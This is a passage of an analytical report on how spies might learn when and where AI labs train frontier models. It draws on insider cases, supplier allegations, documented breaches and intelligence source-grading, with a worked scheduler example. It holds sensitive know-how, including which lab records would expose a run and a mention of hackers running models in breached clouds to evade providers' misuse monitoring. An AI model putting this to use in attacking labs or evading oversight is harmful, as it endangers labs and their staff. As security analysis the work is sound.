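Design documents also stay useful for much longer than a timetable. If Ding had copied a list of running jobs on 21 May 2022, nearly all of those jobs would have ended by the time he downloaded his files in December 2023, about a year and a half later. A competitor could still have learned from a chip design of that age. This may explain why someone hoping to start a company collected the documents he did.

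The only hint in the case about who was using the machines came from a promotional biography that the start-up programme published after the Beijing presentation. It claimed that Google Research, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were using a 10,000-chip platform that Ding had built. The Wire China quotes this claim without confirming it. Even if the claim was accurate, it did not include a site, date or model.

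Ding might have been able to learn more about schedules through his job than he took, since he had permission to see information about the models that the data centers supported. The public record does not show whether he could see the job queue, but it does show that his permissions had limits. Two days after he resigned, Google's systems denied him access to some of the internal documents he tried to open.

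In August 2022, Ding's prospective partner at Rongshu asked him whether Google's internal document library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that the knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Whether or not he was legally right, a lab can't take back what any former employee remembers. An engineer probably remembers how a system works for years, but hardly anyone could recite a scheduler's records from memory.

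### Suppliers, contractors and the Megaspeed allegations

Someone outside the lab can know about a cluster before most of the lab's staff have used it. A company that sells AI chips needs to know how many the customer wants and when, and often where to send them. Suppose a lab orders 50,000 chips for delivery to one site in January and needs three months to install them. Someone who sees the order knows several months ahead that the site could begin a large run in about April, but not whether the lab will use the chips for training, experiments or answering users.

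Suppliers learn less from orders placed through intermediaries. The chip company may sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a data center company, which rents the machines to a lab. Each company knows its own customer but perhaps little about the next one. A chip company's support engineers may learn more if a customer asks them to help with a failing job.

TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that American officials believe Alice Huang, an executive of Megaspeed, was a spy for Beijing. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data center company that buys chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. Because Alice Huang was personally close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the Republican leaders of three committees in the House of Representatives asked him to explain his dealings with her.

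Jensen Huang told Congress that he does not believe he gave her sensitive data and that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). Beijing denies that she was its spy. Megaspeed has promised to cooperate with the American authorities (Scripps News, *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation*, 2026).

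Holt (2026), in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*, reported on 8 December that the Justice Department had charged an executive who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting Nvidia chips to China. Holt also mentions reports that Alice Huang was not the only Megaspeed executive in contact with China's spy agency. American prosecutors have not charged Huang with spying. Such contact could mean many things, and the officials' evidence is not public.

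Nobody has shown that Alice Huang, or anyone else at Megaspeed, passed on a lab's training schedule. The allegations matter here because of what someone in such a position could learn. Nvidia's senior managers presumably know which companies have ordered the most chips and when those companies expect delivery. A data center company knows which customers rent its machines, and for how long. Either kind of information would help a government decide which sites to watch more closely.

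Most of the public cases about suppliers concern the movement of chips, not information. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two such cases. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro over exports to China. It is easier to prove that servers were shipped illegally than that someone disclosed a customer's plans in conversation, so the public record probably understates how much information leaks through suppliers, though it doesn't show by how much.

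Contractors are in a similar position, except that some work inside the lab's own systems. A cooling technician may know only that a hall must stay available until the end of June. An outsourced IT worker with wide permissions could see much more, including calendars and scheduler records, without taking part in the research. China has publicised a case of its own involving an outsourced IT contractor, but its 2026 account leaves out details that outsiders would need to check it. The account is therefore evidence that Chinese officials want people to worry about contractors, but it provides little evidence of what a contractor at an AI lab could learn.

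### Klaus Fuchs and the first atomic test

No human source is publicly known to have reported the date and place of a frontier training run. The closest well-documented equivalent is the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, because it had a decisive event planned for a set date at a secret site, and the Soviet Union had sources inside the project.

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, chiefly out of political belief. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, and joined its theoretical division.

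On 2 June 1945 Fuchs met Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence, in nearby Santa Fe. He gave Gold a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and, according to his 1950 confession, told him that the first test would take place in July. The test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July in the desert some 200 miles south of Los Alamos, so Fuchs had given about six weeks' notice. It is less clear how precisely he described the site.

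A Soviet intelligence memorandum of July 1945, made public after the Cold War, gives 10 July as the expected date of the test, which was six days too early. American planners had themselves first aimed for 4 July and then moved the date. The memorandum cites several sources, and Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, was also passing secrets to the Soviet Union, so the date may not have come from Fuchs.

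Fuchs knew this much even though General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, had a strict policy of telling people only what they needed to know for their own work. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there be free to discuss problems across groups, and they held regular meetings to do so. Fuchs's calculations also required him to understand how the bomb worked. A laboratory could hardly hide the approximate date of a test from the people preparing for it.

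Other insiders knew far less. The day after meeting Fuchs, Gold collected information from David Greenglass, an army machinist who also worked at Los Alamos. Greenglass supplied rough sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosive parts, which he knew from the workshop. He gave Gold much less information than Fuchs did because he only had to make pieces of the weapon, while Fuchs's job required understanding all of it.

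Compartmentalisation did restrict what Fuchs knew about places. Before Los Alamos, he worked in New York on a method of separating uranium for a huge production plant. Gold later recalled that Fuchs thought the plant would be somewhere in Georgia or Alabama, but it was at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Fuchs could do calculations for the plant without knowing where it was, much as an AI researcher today can send a job to a cluster knowing only its name.

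Fuchs also could not always report what he knew. After he left New York in the summer of 1944, Gold lost touch with him for about six months, just as Fuchs was gaining access to the most important part of the project. They met on 2 June 1945 and not again until 19 September, two months after the Trinity test. If the Americans had postponed the test until August, Fuchs could not have told Gold until after it had taken place. The 109 days between the meetings were two weeks longer than GPT-4's training run.

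## What intercepted messages and breached computer systems could show

A lab's computers record a training run as it happens, often to the second. A foreign intelligence service that can copy these records does not have to wait for a source to meet a courier, as the Soviets did with Klaus Fuchs. But most of the records are meant to help engineers keep machines working. They rarely include the reason a job matters, and many identify its location only by a name that means nothing outside the company.

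### Content, metadata and machine records

The content of a message is what one person wrote or said to another. Metadata is data about the message, such as who sent it, to whom, when, and how large it was. A machine record is an entry that software makes automatically, such as the time a job started, and it exists even if nobody mentions the job.

Suppose a manager at the invented lab with three sites emails South's landlord in April to say the lab will need the whole building from 4 May. An interceptor who reads the email learns a date and a place. An interceptor with only the metadata learns that the two companies exchanged 40 emails that week instead of the usual five. South's scheduler may have no entry until somebody submits the job, but after that it records the time to the minute.

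Message content is the only one of these sources that regularly reveals intentions, but it is also the least precise, because people exaggerate, use code names and change their minds. Metadata often remains visible when encryption hides the content, but it doesn't show what the messages are about, and 40 emails could concern an unpaid bill. Machine records are usually the most accurate evidence of what has happened, but they reveal little about what anyone plans to do next.

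### What each kind of record holds

The next table covers five kinds of record that an AI lab and its suppliers would normally keep, though practices differ between companies.

| Record | Purpose | Timing | Place | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chat and email | Often explained by the people doing the work | Planned dates, delays and complaints | Usually a nickname or a region | People are vague, hopeful or out of date |
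| Experiment tracker | The run's settings and results, sometimes with notes on its aim | The start, and progress from hour to hour | Sometimes the names of machines | A large trial run can look like the final run |
| Scheduler records | A job name and the team that submitted it | Exact starts, stops and time limits | A cluster's internal name | One run can appear as dozens of jobs |
| Cloud account and billing records | Little beyond the customer and the type of machine | Contract dates and monthly use | A region, or a building in the provider's own files | The customer may be paying for idle machines |
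| Facility systems | None | Changes in power and cooling from minute to minute | The exact building or hall | Different kinds of work can draw similar power |

Researchers log the settings and results of each run, such as how quickly the model's prediction errors are falling, in software called an experiment tracker. It is probably the best single record of progress, but someone who doesn't know the project may struggle to pick out the important run, because researchers log hundreds of trials in the same place and often copy settings from one run to the next.

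Scheduler records have the opposite weakness because they cover every job, including many that no intelligence service wants. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 jobs at ByteDance over three months, or roughly 8,500 a day. Sorting them by size would remove most of the irrelevant ones, but the single run that started 28 times in ten days could appear as 28 separate jobs, none longer than a few days.

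Billing records are slower because many suppliers bill monthly. A lab that has reserved machines for a year may also pay the same whether they are busy or idle. A bill can include someone else's computing, too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) mentions an intruder who set up AI machines in a victim's cloud account in April 2026, at the victim's expense.

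Facility systems are the software that controls a building's power, cooling, doors and maintenance. They are the most reliable evidence of a cluster's location because they are tied to a specific building. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to infer what chips are doing from power use and similar outside measures if a state were trying to hide the work. Their preferred methods for verifying a treaty need far more cooperation. For example, a data center would keep a registry of what its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run part of the declared work to check it. A spy who copied the registry could not ask for the re-run and would have to consider whether someone had planted the entries.

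### One scheduler entry

Suppose an intruder in the invented lab's network copies this entry on 10 May.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job name | heron-7 |
| Team | 12 |
| Chips | 20,000 |
| Machines | Cluster C |
| Submitted | 1 May, 16:20 |
| Started | 4 May, 02:10 |
| Time limit | 60 days |
| Status | Running |

The entry shows that the job will take 20,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, if it uses its full time. That is slightly less than the 30.84 million Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. To estimate the number of calculations, an analyst also has to know the type of chip and how efficiently the job uses it. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per chip per second, a plausible figure for an H100, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵. That is a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so heron-7 could be the training run for a modest flagship model, a large experiment or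 one stage of a larger run.

Some schedulers count machines instead of chips, and a typical machine holds eight chips. An analyst who mistook 20,000 machines for 20,000 chips would underestimate the job's size by a factor of eight.

The run's end date is uncertain. The job must stop by 3 July under its present limit, but engineers often request more time than they expect to need, and they can resubmit the job if it runs out of time. If heron-7 broke down as often for its size as the 16,000-chip system cited in *From Detection to Recovery*, it would be interrupted about 580 times in 60 days. Many schedulers would then show a long series of shorter jobs, which the analyst would have to recognise as one run. Anyone who had seen the queue on 1 May would have had about two and a half days' notice of the start.

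The entry does not give the purpose of "Heron", which might be a new model, a test of new networking equipment or a batch of synthetic data. The intruder needs another record, such as a researcher's note in the experiment tracker that heron-7 is the reinforcement learning stage of the next flagship model. Without that note, an analyst might assume from the 20,000 chips that the job is pre-training.

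It also doesn't give the physical site, because "Cluster C" is only a label. The rental contract or the landlord's files might list Cluster C as capacity in South's second hall. But each added record adds a chance of error, since teams reuse project names and one cluster name can cover machines in two buildings. If the analyst has a 90% chance of matching the job to the right purpose and an independent 90% chance of matching the cluster to the right building, the chance of getting both right is 81%. If each chance is 70%, it falls to 49%.

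### Inside the lab, inside the cloud provider and on the line

What a spy can see of heron-7 depends heavily on what the spy has access to. An intruder might be inside the lab's own network or that of a cloud provider that rents machines to the lab. An interceptor might be tapping a communications channel, such as a telephone network or the cable between two data centers.

| Position | What it could show of heron-7 | What would probably stay hidden |
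|---|---|---|
| The lab's network | The job's name, size and start; its purpose and results, if the account has permission to see them | The street address, if the lab knows the site only as a cloud region |
| The cloud provider's network | The customer, the building, and 2,500 machines that have been busy since 4 May | The job's name, purpose and results |
| A communications channel | How much data moves between the sites, and who at the lab is writing to the landlord | The content, as long as the encryption holds |

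Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies normally encrypt messages and files in transit, so an interceptor gets only the metadata. This encryption does little against an intruder using an employee's account, because the lab's systems unscramble the data for that account. End-to-end encryption gives the keys only to the people in the conversation, so even the company running the service can't read their messages. Workplace chat services generally don't use it, partly because employers want to search and archive their staff's messages.

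Customer isolation keeps a cloud provider's customers out of one another's data and restricts what the provider's own staff can see. An intruder who gets into one customer's account should therefore learn nothing about a lab renting other machines from the same provider. An intruder in the provider's management systems could see which customer has which machines, but not necessarily what the machines are calculating. Confidential computing adds protection by keeping data encrypted in memory while the chips work on it. Scher and Thiergart warn that current AI chips may not be secure enough for this protection to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

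The lab's network is especially useful to a spy because its records follow a job from one provider to another. If the lab moves heron-7 to another provider in June, the lab's scheduler or tracker will probably show the change, while the provider at South will know only that the customer has left. An intruder at one provider may also see only a fraction of a lab's work. OpenAI rented mainly from three companies in 2026, so an intruder at any one of them could miss a run on another's machines.

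Intercepted traffic can show that something has changed without showing what the change means. In March, Middle and South pre-train the new model together, so data flows between them almost continuously. In May that traffic stops. An interceptor could correctly conclude that the joint work had ended but wrongly assume that the lab had finished the model, when South was continuing the work alone. The one clue to the handover would be a short burst of traffic as Middle sent South the latest checkpoint. A 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about 13 minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second, and the transfer could easily pass for a routine backup.

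### What intruders have reached

There is little public evidence of states breaking into frontier labs. Google reported in February 2026 that it had not observed state-backed hacking groups attacking frontier models directly. The NSA's statement that foreign services are targeting AI labs is compatible with Google's report, since a service can target a lab's staff or research without attacking a model. Most disclosed cases involve other kinds of victims, and none is known to have exposed a frontier lab's training schedule or the location of a training run.

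#### Conversations and email

The most relevant case is a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Verdict (2024) adds that executives knew of the breach by April 2023, chose not to disclose it, and believed the hacker was an individual with no ties to a foreign government. All of this comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times. They described stolen design details but mentioned no training schedules or cluster locations, although employees discussing new technology could well have mentioned dates.

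Hackers linked to China have also shown an interest in AI policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes a group that the company calls TA419, which impersonated well-known economists and AI experts to steal passwords. In February 2026, the group wrote to a think-tank analyst under the name of a senior Anthropic employee, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the email asked for comments on the military use of Claude. Using an employee's name does not require access to Anthropic's systems, and nobody has reported that the group had such access.

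In July the group sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. One recipient, Alex Engler of the University of Pennsylvania, thought the email seemed slightly off, asked others in the field, and realised the sender was an impostor. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people. Proofpoint took this as a sign that the group was interested in policymaking as well as in stealing technology. The campaign is not known to have revealed any training schedule or cluster location. A policy expert's inbox might contain a rough launch date if a lab had briefed the expert in advance, but it would be unlikely to contain a cluster's location.

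Another group, which Google calls UNC6508 and links to China, collected email on a much larger scale. It spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in the United States and Canada between September 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). The group arranged to receive copies of any email that contained one of nearly 150 search terms. The subjects it wanted included AI, military strategy, unmanned vehicles and medical research. Google did not name the victims, and it has not said that the emails contained any training schedule or cluster location.

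When a service collects messages in bulk, a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss an email saying only that heron-7 starts on Monday. UNC6508's list of search terms also included particular people's phone numbers and email addresses, so it would catch that email if one of them sent it. A service must already know who works on what to choose those people well, and a human source could help with that.

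#### Telephone and cloud companies

The largest known breach of telephone companies mostly exposed metadata. In November 2024 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen customers' call records from several American companies, as well as the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and information connected with court-ordered surveillance. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 affected organisations in the United States and victims in 80 countries. Neither agency has reported that the hackers learned about AI training runs. Call records could show that a lab's executives had started calling a data center company every day, but not what they were arranging.

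In 2023 another group linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, whose department enforces the export controls on AI chips. The breach affected email accounts, not the machines that Microsoft rents to AI developers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published a detailed investigation in 2024 and did not report any loss of training schedules or cluster locations. The American government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining the telephone breaches. The dismissals made an equally thorough public account of the telephone breaches less likely.

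Russian intelligence came closer to the access a spy inside a cloud provider would have. From late November 2023 until January 2024, it read the email of some of Microsoft's senior managers and security and legal staff. Microsoft was then OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so these emails could have touched on OpenAI's plans, but Microsoft disclosed no such loss. In March 2024 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it hosts for customers, so an intruder can read a cloud company's email without reaching its customers' computing jobs.

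Google's September 2026 report concerns clouds more directly, though its subject is the theft of computing power. Google suspects that UNC6508 ran openly available AI models on machines in its victims' cloud accounts. According to SiliconANGLE, this kept the group's use of AI away from commercial companies that monitor their own models for misuse. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the work stayed inside the victim's cloud. The published accounts do not mention training schedules or the locations of AI labs' clusters.

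The same report describes criminals who took proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of thieves who stole drug research and an AI model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both. Victims of extortion learn of the theft because the thief tells them. A foreign intelligence service that copied a training schedule would have reason to hide the theft, so the disclosed cases probably overrepresent criminals relative to spies.

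#### The Claude Mythos drafts

In March 2026, details of an unreleased Anthropic model became public without any known intrusion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company had left the material in an unsecured online store that anyone could search. Fortune (2026) reviewed a draft blog post that named the model as Claude Mythos, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model that it called its most capable so far. One researcher from the security company LayerX and another from the University of Cambridge assessed the files separately. According to Quartz, the Cambridge researcher counted nearly 3,000 that had not appeared on Anthropic's public pages. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up a content management tool and restricted access after Fortune contacted it.

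The drafts revealed the model's existence, a name and some of its abilities, but the files are not known to have included a training schedule or cluster location. Early customers were already using the model by then, so the exposure would have done little to help a government follow its pre-training. It was more useful as a warning that a more capable system was close to release. The drafts also used two names for the same model, so an analyst who had obtained only fragments might have counted two models.

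Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). A finished product's code is a different kind of secret from a timetable of the lab's computing, and nobody has reported finding such a timetable in the leaked code.

### Would one flaw in Slack or an iPhone be enough?

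Hendrycks and colleagues claim that all a state needs to spy on AI projects at most companies is "a Slack or iPhone zero-day software exploit". Slack is a workplace chat service, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no case or study to support the claim.

The claim has some merit. Many companies use the same few products, so one flaw could in principle expose several labs. Staff use chat to explain what a project is for, complain about delays and decide what to postpone, information that scheduler records usually lack. Engineers also often have their systems post automatic alerts in a chat channel, so chat logs include some machine records. A phone can also reveal its owner's movements, which might include regular trips to a particular data center.

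Even so, an analyst could read a year of a lab's chat and still not learn the most important facts about a training run. Staff who write "C is down again" about a cluster have no reason to add its address. Planned dates slip, and staff may announce the change in a meeting or in a channel that the intruder cannot see. One person's phone shows only that person's part of the work. The OpenAI breach also gave only a partial view, as the hacker could read what employees wrote about their technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds it.

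The claim is therefore reasonable if "spy on" means learning roughly what a company is working on. The Mythos drafts suggest that even exploiting a flaw in either product may be unnecessary, since they became public without anyone doing so. But the claim appears in a passage about how states could expand their options for cyberattacks on AI projects. For an attack, a government would need at least one machine record and another record linking it to a building, both recent. Also breaking into the systems that hold those records would raise the risk that the lab notices, and perhaps that it mistakes the spying for the start of an attack.

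### AI-assisted hacking and weaker encryption

AI may make flaws like these easier to find. According to SiliconANGLE, Google in May 2026 described criminals who had used AI to create a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, the first such case it had confirmed. The September report described another criminal campaign in which AI agents gathered thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours with little human help. Google had not yet seen anyone deploy an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, and a group linked to China tried to build an automated tool with Google's Gemini but did not get it working. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a growing shift among attackers from simple prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. Software companies can use the same abilities to find and fix their own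 flaws, so it is not clear that spies will gain access more often overall.

AI more clearly helps a spy who already has access. It can translate and summarise a year of chat, identify 28 restarts as parts of one run, or match a code name in an email to a job in the scheduler. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, if AI cut the time a report takes to reach the agency from 15 days to two, the government would have 58 days left after corroboration instead of 45. AI would not make the lab's conversations more accurate, and a model asked to find the most important run might give a confident but wrong answer.

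Interception depends more on encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time but a large enough quantum computer could. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Messages that a company encrypts with the older methods would remain at risk.

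A practical attack on widely used encryption would let a spy on a communications channel read messages as well as their metadata. The interceptor who could see only that the lab and South's landlord had exchanged 40 emails could now read the one about 4 May. An intruder with an employee's account would gain much less, because the intruder could already read that employee's email. The attack would not automatically break the isolation between customers in a cloud, which also relies on permissions and on the physical separation of machines.

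A state could also record encrypted traffic now and read it once it can break the encryption. This is a serious danger for secrets that matter for decades, such as the names of agents or the design of a weapon, but a training schedule goes out of date much sooner. If a service recorded a lab's emails in December 2026 and could read them two years later, a 100-day run under way when they were recorded would have been over for about 21 months or more. The old emails could still reveal what the lab's code names meant, which landlords it used and how far its launches usually slipped, which could help an analyst interpret newer records.

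## Judging whether a secret report is true

Suppose a source inside the invented lab reports that heron-7 is running at South. The source could be right, mistaken, inventing the story for money, or passing on what the lab's own government wants a rival to believe. An analyst can rarely go and look, and so has to judge the report from what the agency knows about the source and what else it has collected.

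### Grading the source and the report

Many Western armed forces and police services grade each report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the report's credibility. This method is often called the Admiralty system, after the British naval staff who introduced it around the start of the Second World War.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
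|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other independent sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for a judgement | 6 | No basis for a judgement |

F is not worse than E. It means that the agency does not yet know, which is normal for a new source.

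The grades for a source and a report can differ widely. An infrastructure engineer whose last five reports were accurate might deserve a B, but if the engineer passes on a colleague's guess about why managers want heron-7, that report may only be a 4. An E source may give a start date that an intercepted email confirms. Reliability also depends on the subject, which a single letter doesn't show. The same engineer may be excellent on start times but poor on managers' reasons.

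In practice, people tend to let one grade influence the other. Researchers working for the US Army in the 1960s found that officers mostly gave matching grades, such as B2. The wording of the grades is also vague, so "usually reliable" might mean 70% to one analyst and 90% to another.

### Corroboration, circular reporting and deception

Corroboration is agreement between sources who learned the same thing separately. In circular reporting, one claim arrives through several channels and looks like several claims. For example, a technician at South tells a salesperson that "the big model" is in the second hall. The salesperson tells a consultant who works for a foreign agency, and a trade newsletter prints the story. The agency now has the consultant's report, the newsletter and perhaps an intercepted email that quotes the newsletter, but all three come from one technician. Agencies often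 miss this because each hides its sources from the others to protect them.

A fabricator invents information, or pretends to have access to it, usually for money, asylum or attention. A controlled source reports what a rival service chooses. The source may be a willing double agent, or may unknowingly pass on false information that the rival planted for them to find.

Sources controlled by an adversary can corroborate one another's false reports. During the Second World War, Britain controlled practically all of Germany's agents in the country. One of them, Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, told the Germans after the Normandy landings that the main attack would still come near Calais. Other controlled agents had supported the same story, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. German analysts could not verify the story by comparing these agents' reports, because one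 British organisation was behind them all.

### Honest mistakes inside a lab

Sources at an AI lab can be wrong without anyone deceiving them. People talk about projects they can't see, and one team's guess about another team's work can soon be repeated as fact. Reused code names make this worse. If the lab used "Heron" for a trial in January and for its flagship model in May, someone who remembers the January trial will sincerely describe the wrong job.

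Plans also change after people have reported them. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes insiders who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek suffered a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. The company was then adapting its work to different chips, and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. 36Kr attributed V4's delay partly to the move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. An engineer who left that summer could have honestly reported that DeepSeek would train its next model on Huawei chips, but ChinaTalk concludes that it trained V4 on Nvidia's.

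People who know a project well are often too optimistic about when it will finish. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. If an engineer underestimated by the same proportion, a training run with "40 days left" would need about 65. An agency can correct for this by comparing a source's earlier dates with what happened, and the correction works better if the source is always two weeks too early than if the errors go in both directions.

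### A worked example

Suppose a training run must be at one of ten sites, and an analyst has no reason to prefer any of them, so each has a 10% chance. A source names site A. From the source's past reports, the analyst estimates a 70% chance that the source would name A if the run were there, and a 5% chance if it were elsewhere. The 5% is slightly higher than it would be if the source's mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong sites, because a source might wrongly name a well-known site more often.

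Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence. Here it gives:

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.070 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 61%

In 1,000 such cases, the source would name A correctly 70 times and wrongly 45 times. The analyst should lean towards believing the report, though it has a 39% chance of being wrong.

A second, independent report of the same quality raises the chance that the claim is true from 61% to about 96%. If the second report only repeats the first, the chance stays at 61%, because the repetition would have arrived whether or not the first report was true. An analyst who mistook the repetition for independent confirmation would put the chance at about 96% with only one source.

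Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival controls the source. A controlled source never names A when the run is there, and names it as a decoy half the time when the run is elsewhere. The two probabilities become:

- If the run is at A: 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56
- If it is elsewhere: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14

The report is now only four times more likely if the run is at A than if it is elsewhere, instead of 14 times, so the chance that the run is at A is about 31%. Hearing the source name A should also raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that the rival controls the source, from 20% to about 49%.

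| Evidence | Chance that the run is at A |
|---|---|
| No report | 10% |
| One report from an honest source | 61% |
| One report and a repetition of it | 61% |
| Two independent reports from honest sources | 96% |
| One report, with a 20% chance that the rival controls the source | 31% |
| Two matching reports, with a 20% chance that the rival controls both sources | 30% |

The last row assumes that a rival who controls both sources has them name the same site. Two honest sources would rarely make the same mistake, so if the reports are wrong, the rival almost certainly planted them. The second report therefore adds nothing. The analyst would learn more from evidence the rival could not easily have planted, such as a rental contract that South's landlord signed years before the agency recruited anyone.

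These results depend on how attractive A is as a decoy. If the rival chose evenly among the nine wrong sites, one report would leave the chance that A is the real site at 50% instead of 31%. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, but writing them down makes analysts state how likely they think deception is.

### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made several of these errors before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction described the case in detail in its March 2005 report.

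"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account.

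The Americans could not properly question Curveball because the Germans refused direct access to him. He should have been rated F for reliability, but analysts found his technical details convincing and took the plausibility of his reports as evidence that he was reliable. The large number of reports did not corroborate his claims, since they all came from him.

Powell cited three other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but nobody had attached the warning to that source's original report, so analysts kept using it.

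Satellite images contradicted Curveball's report by showing a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories used. The commission found that analysts explained this away by suggesting that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They used the possibility of deception only to defend the report, when it should also have made them ask whether the report was false.

After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories. They also learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started the secret work. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

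### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes, so he clearly had access to their secrets. He defected to Jordan in August 1995. According to the UN's record of his interview with weapons inspectors on 22 August, he said he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, and that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and missiles. After he defected, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents and admitted to a much bigger biological weapons programme than it had declared.

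In 2002 and 2003, American and British leaders cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq had hidden. They left out his statement that Iraq had destroyed the weapons, which became public only when Newsweek reported it in late February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons at about the same time.

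Officials had reasons to doubt Kamel, because he had helped to conceal the programmes and nothing he said in 1995 could rule out new production by 2002. Leaders should have stated these doubts openly, but they relied on the half of his story that suited them. This failure differed from the one over Curveball because it lay in what leaders chose to tell the public, so better grading of the source would not have prevented it.

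### DeepSeek and Inner Mongolia

In February 2026, outsiders had a much smaller selection of facts to judge when an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia.

#### What the official asserted and withheld

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) gives the fullest account. Besides making the claim about the chips and their location, the official said on 23 February that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official added that the model probably relied on distillation, which means training a model with the help of another model's outputs.

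The official would not reveal the government's source or say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The published account gives no address within Inner Mongolia, a region larger than France and Spain combined, and no number of chips or dates for the training run.

The replies did little to confirm or refute the official's statement. Nvidia declined to comment, the US Commerce Department and DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy criticised export controls in general. The official spoke while Washington was still arguing over which chips Chinese companies could buy, and declined to say whether the news would affect a decision on selling DeepSeek the less powerful H200. The statement could still be true, but an outsider could not tell what the official had left out.

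#### Earlier reports

The technology publication The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model, so the central claim was not entirely new. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the report alleged that companies had installed the chips in data centers in unnamed countries, passed an inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Tom's Hardware said the story relied on six unnamed sources. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and, according to The Decoder, said it had no evidence of these "phantom data centers".

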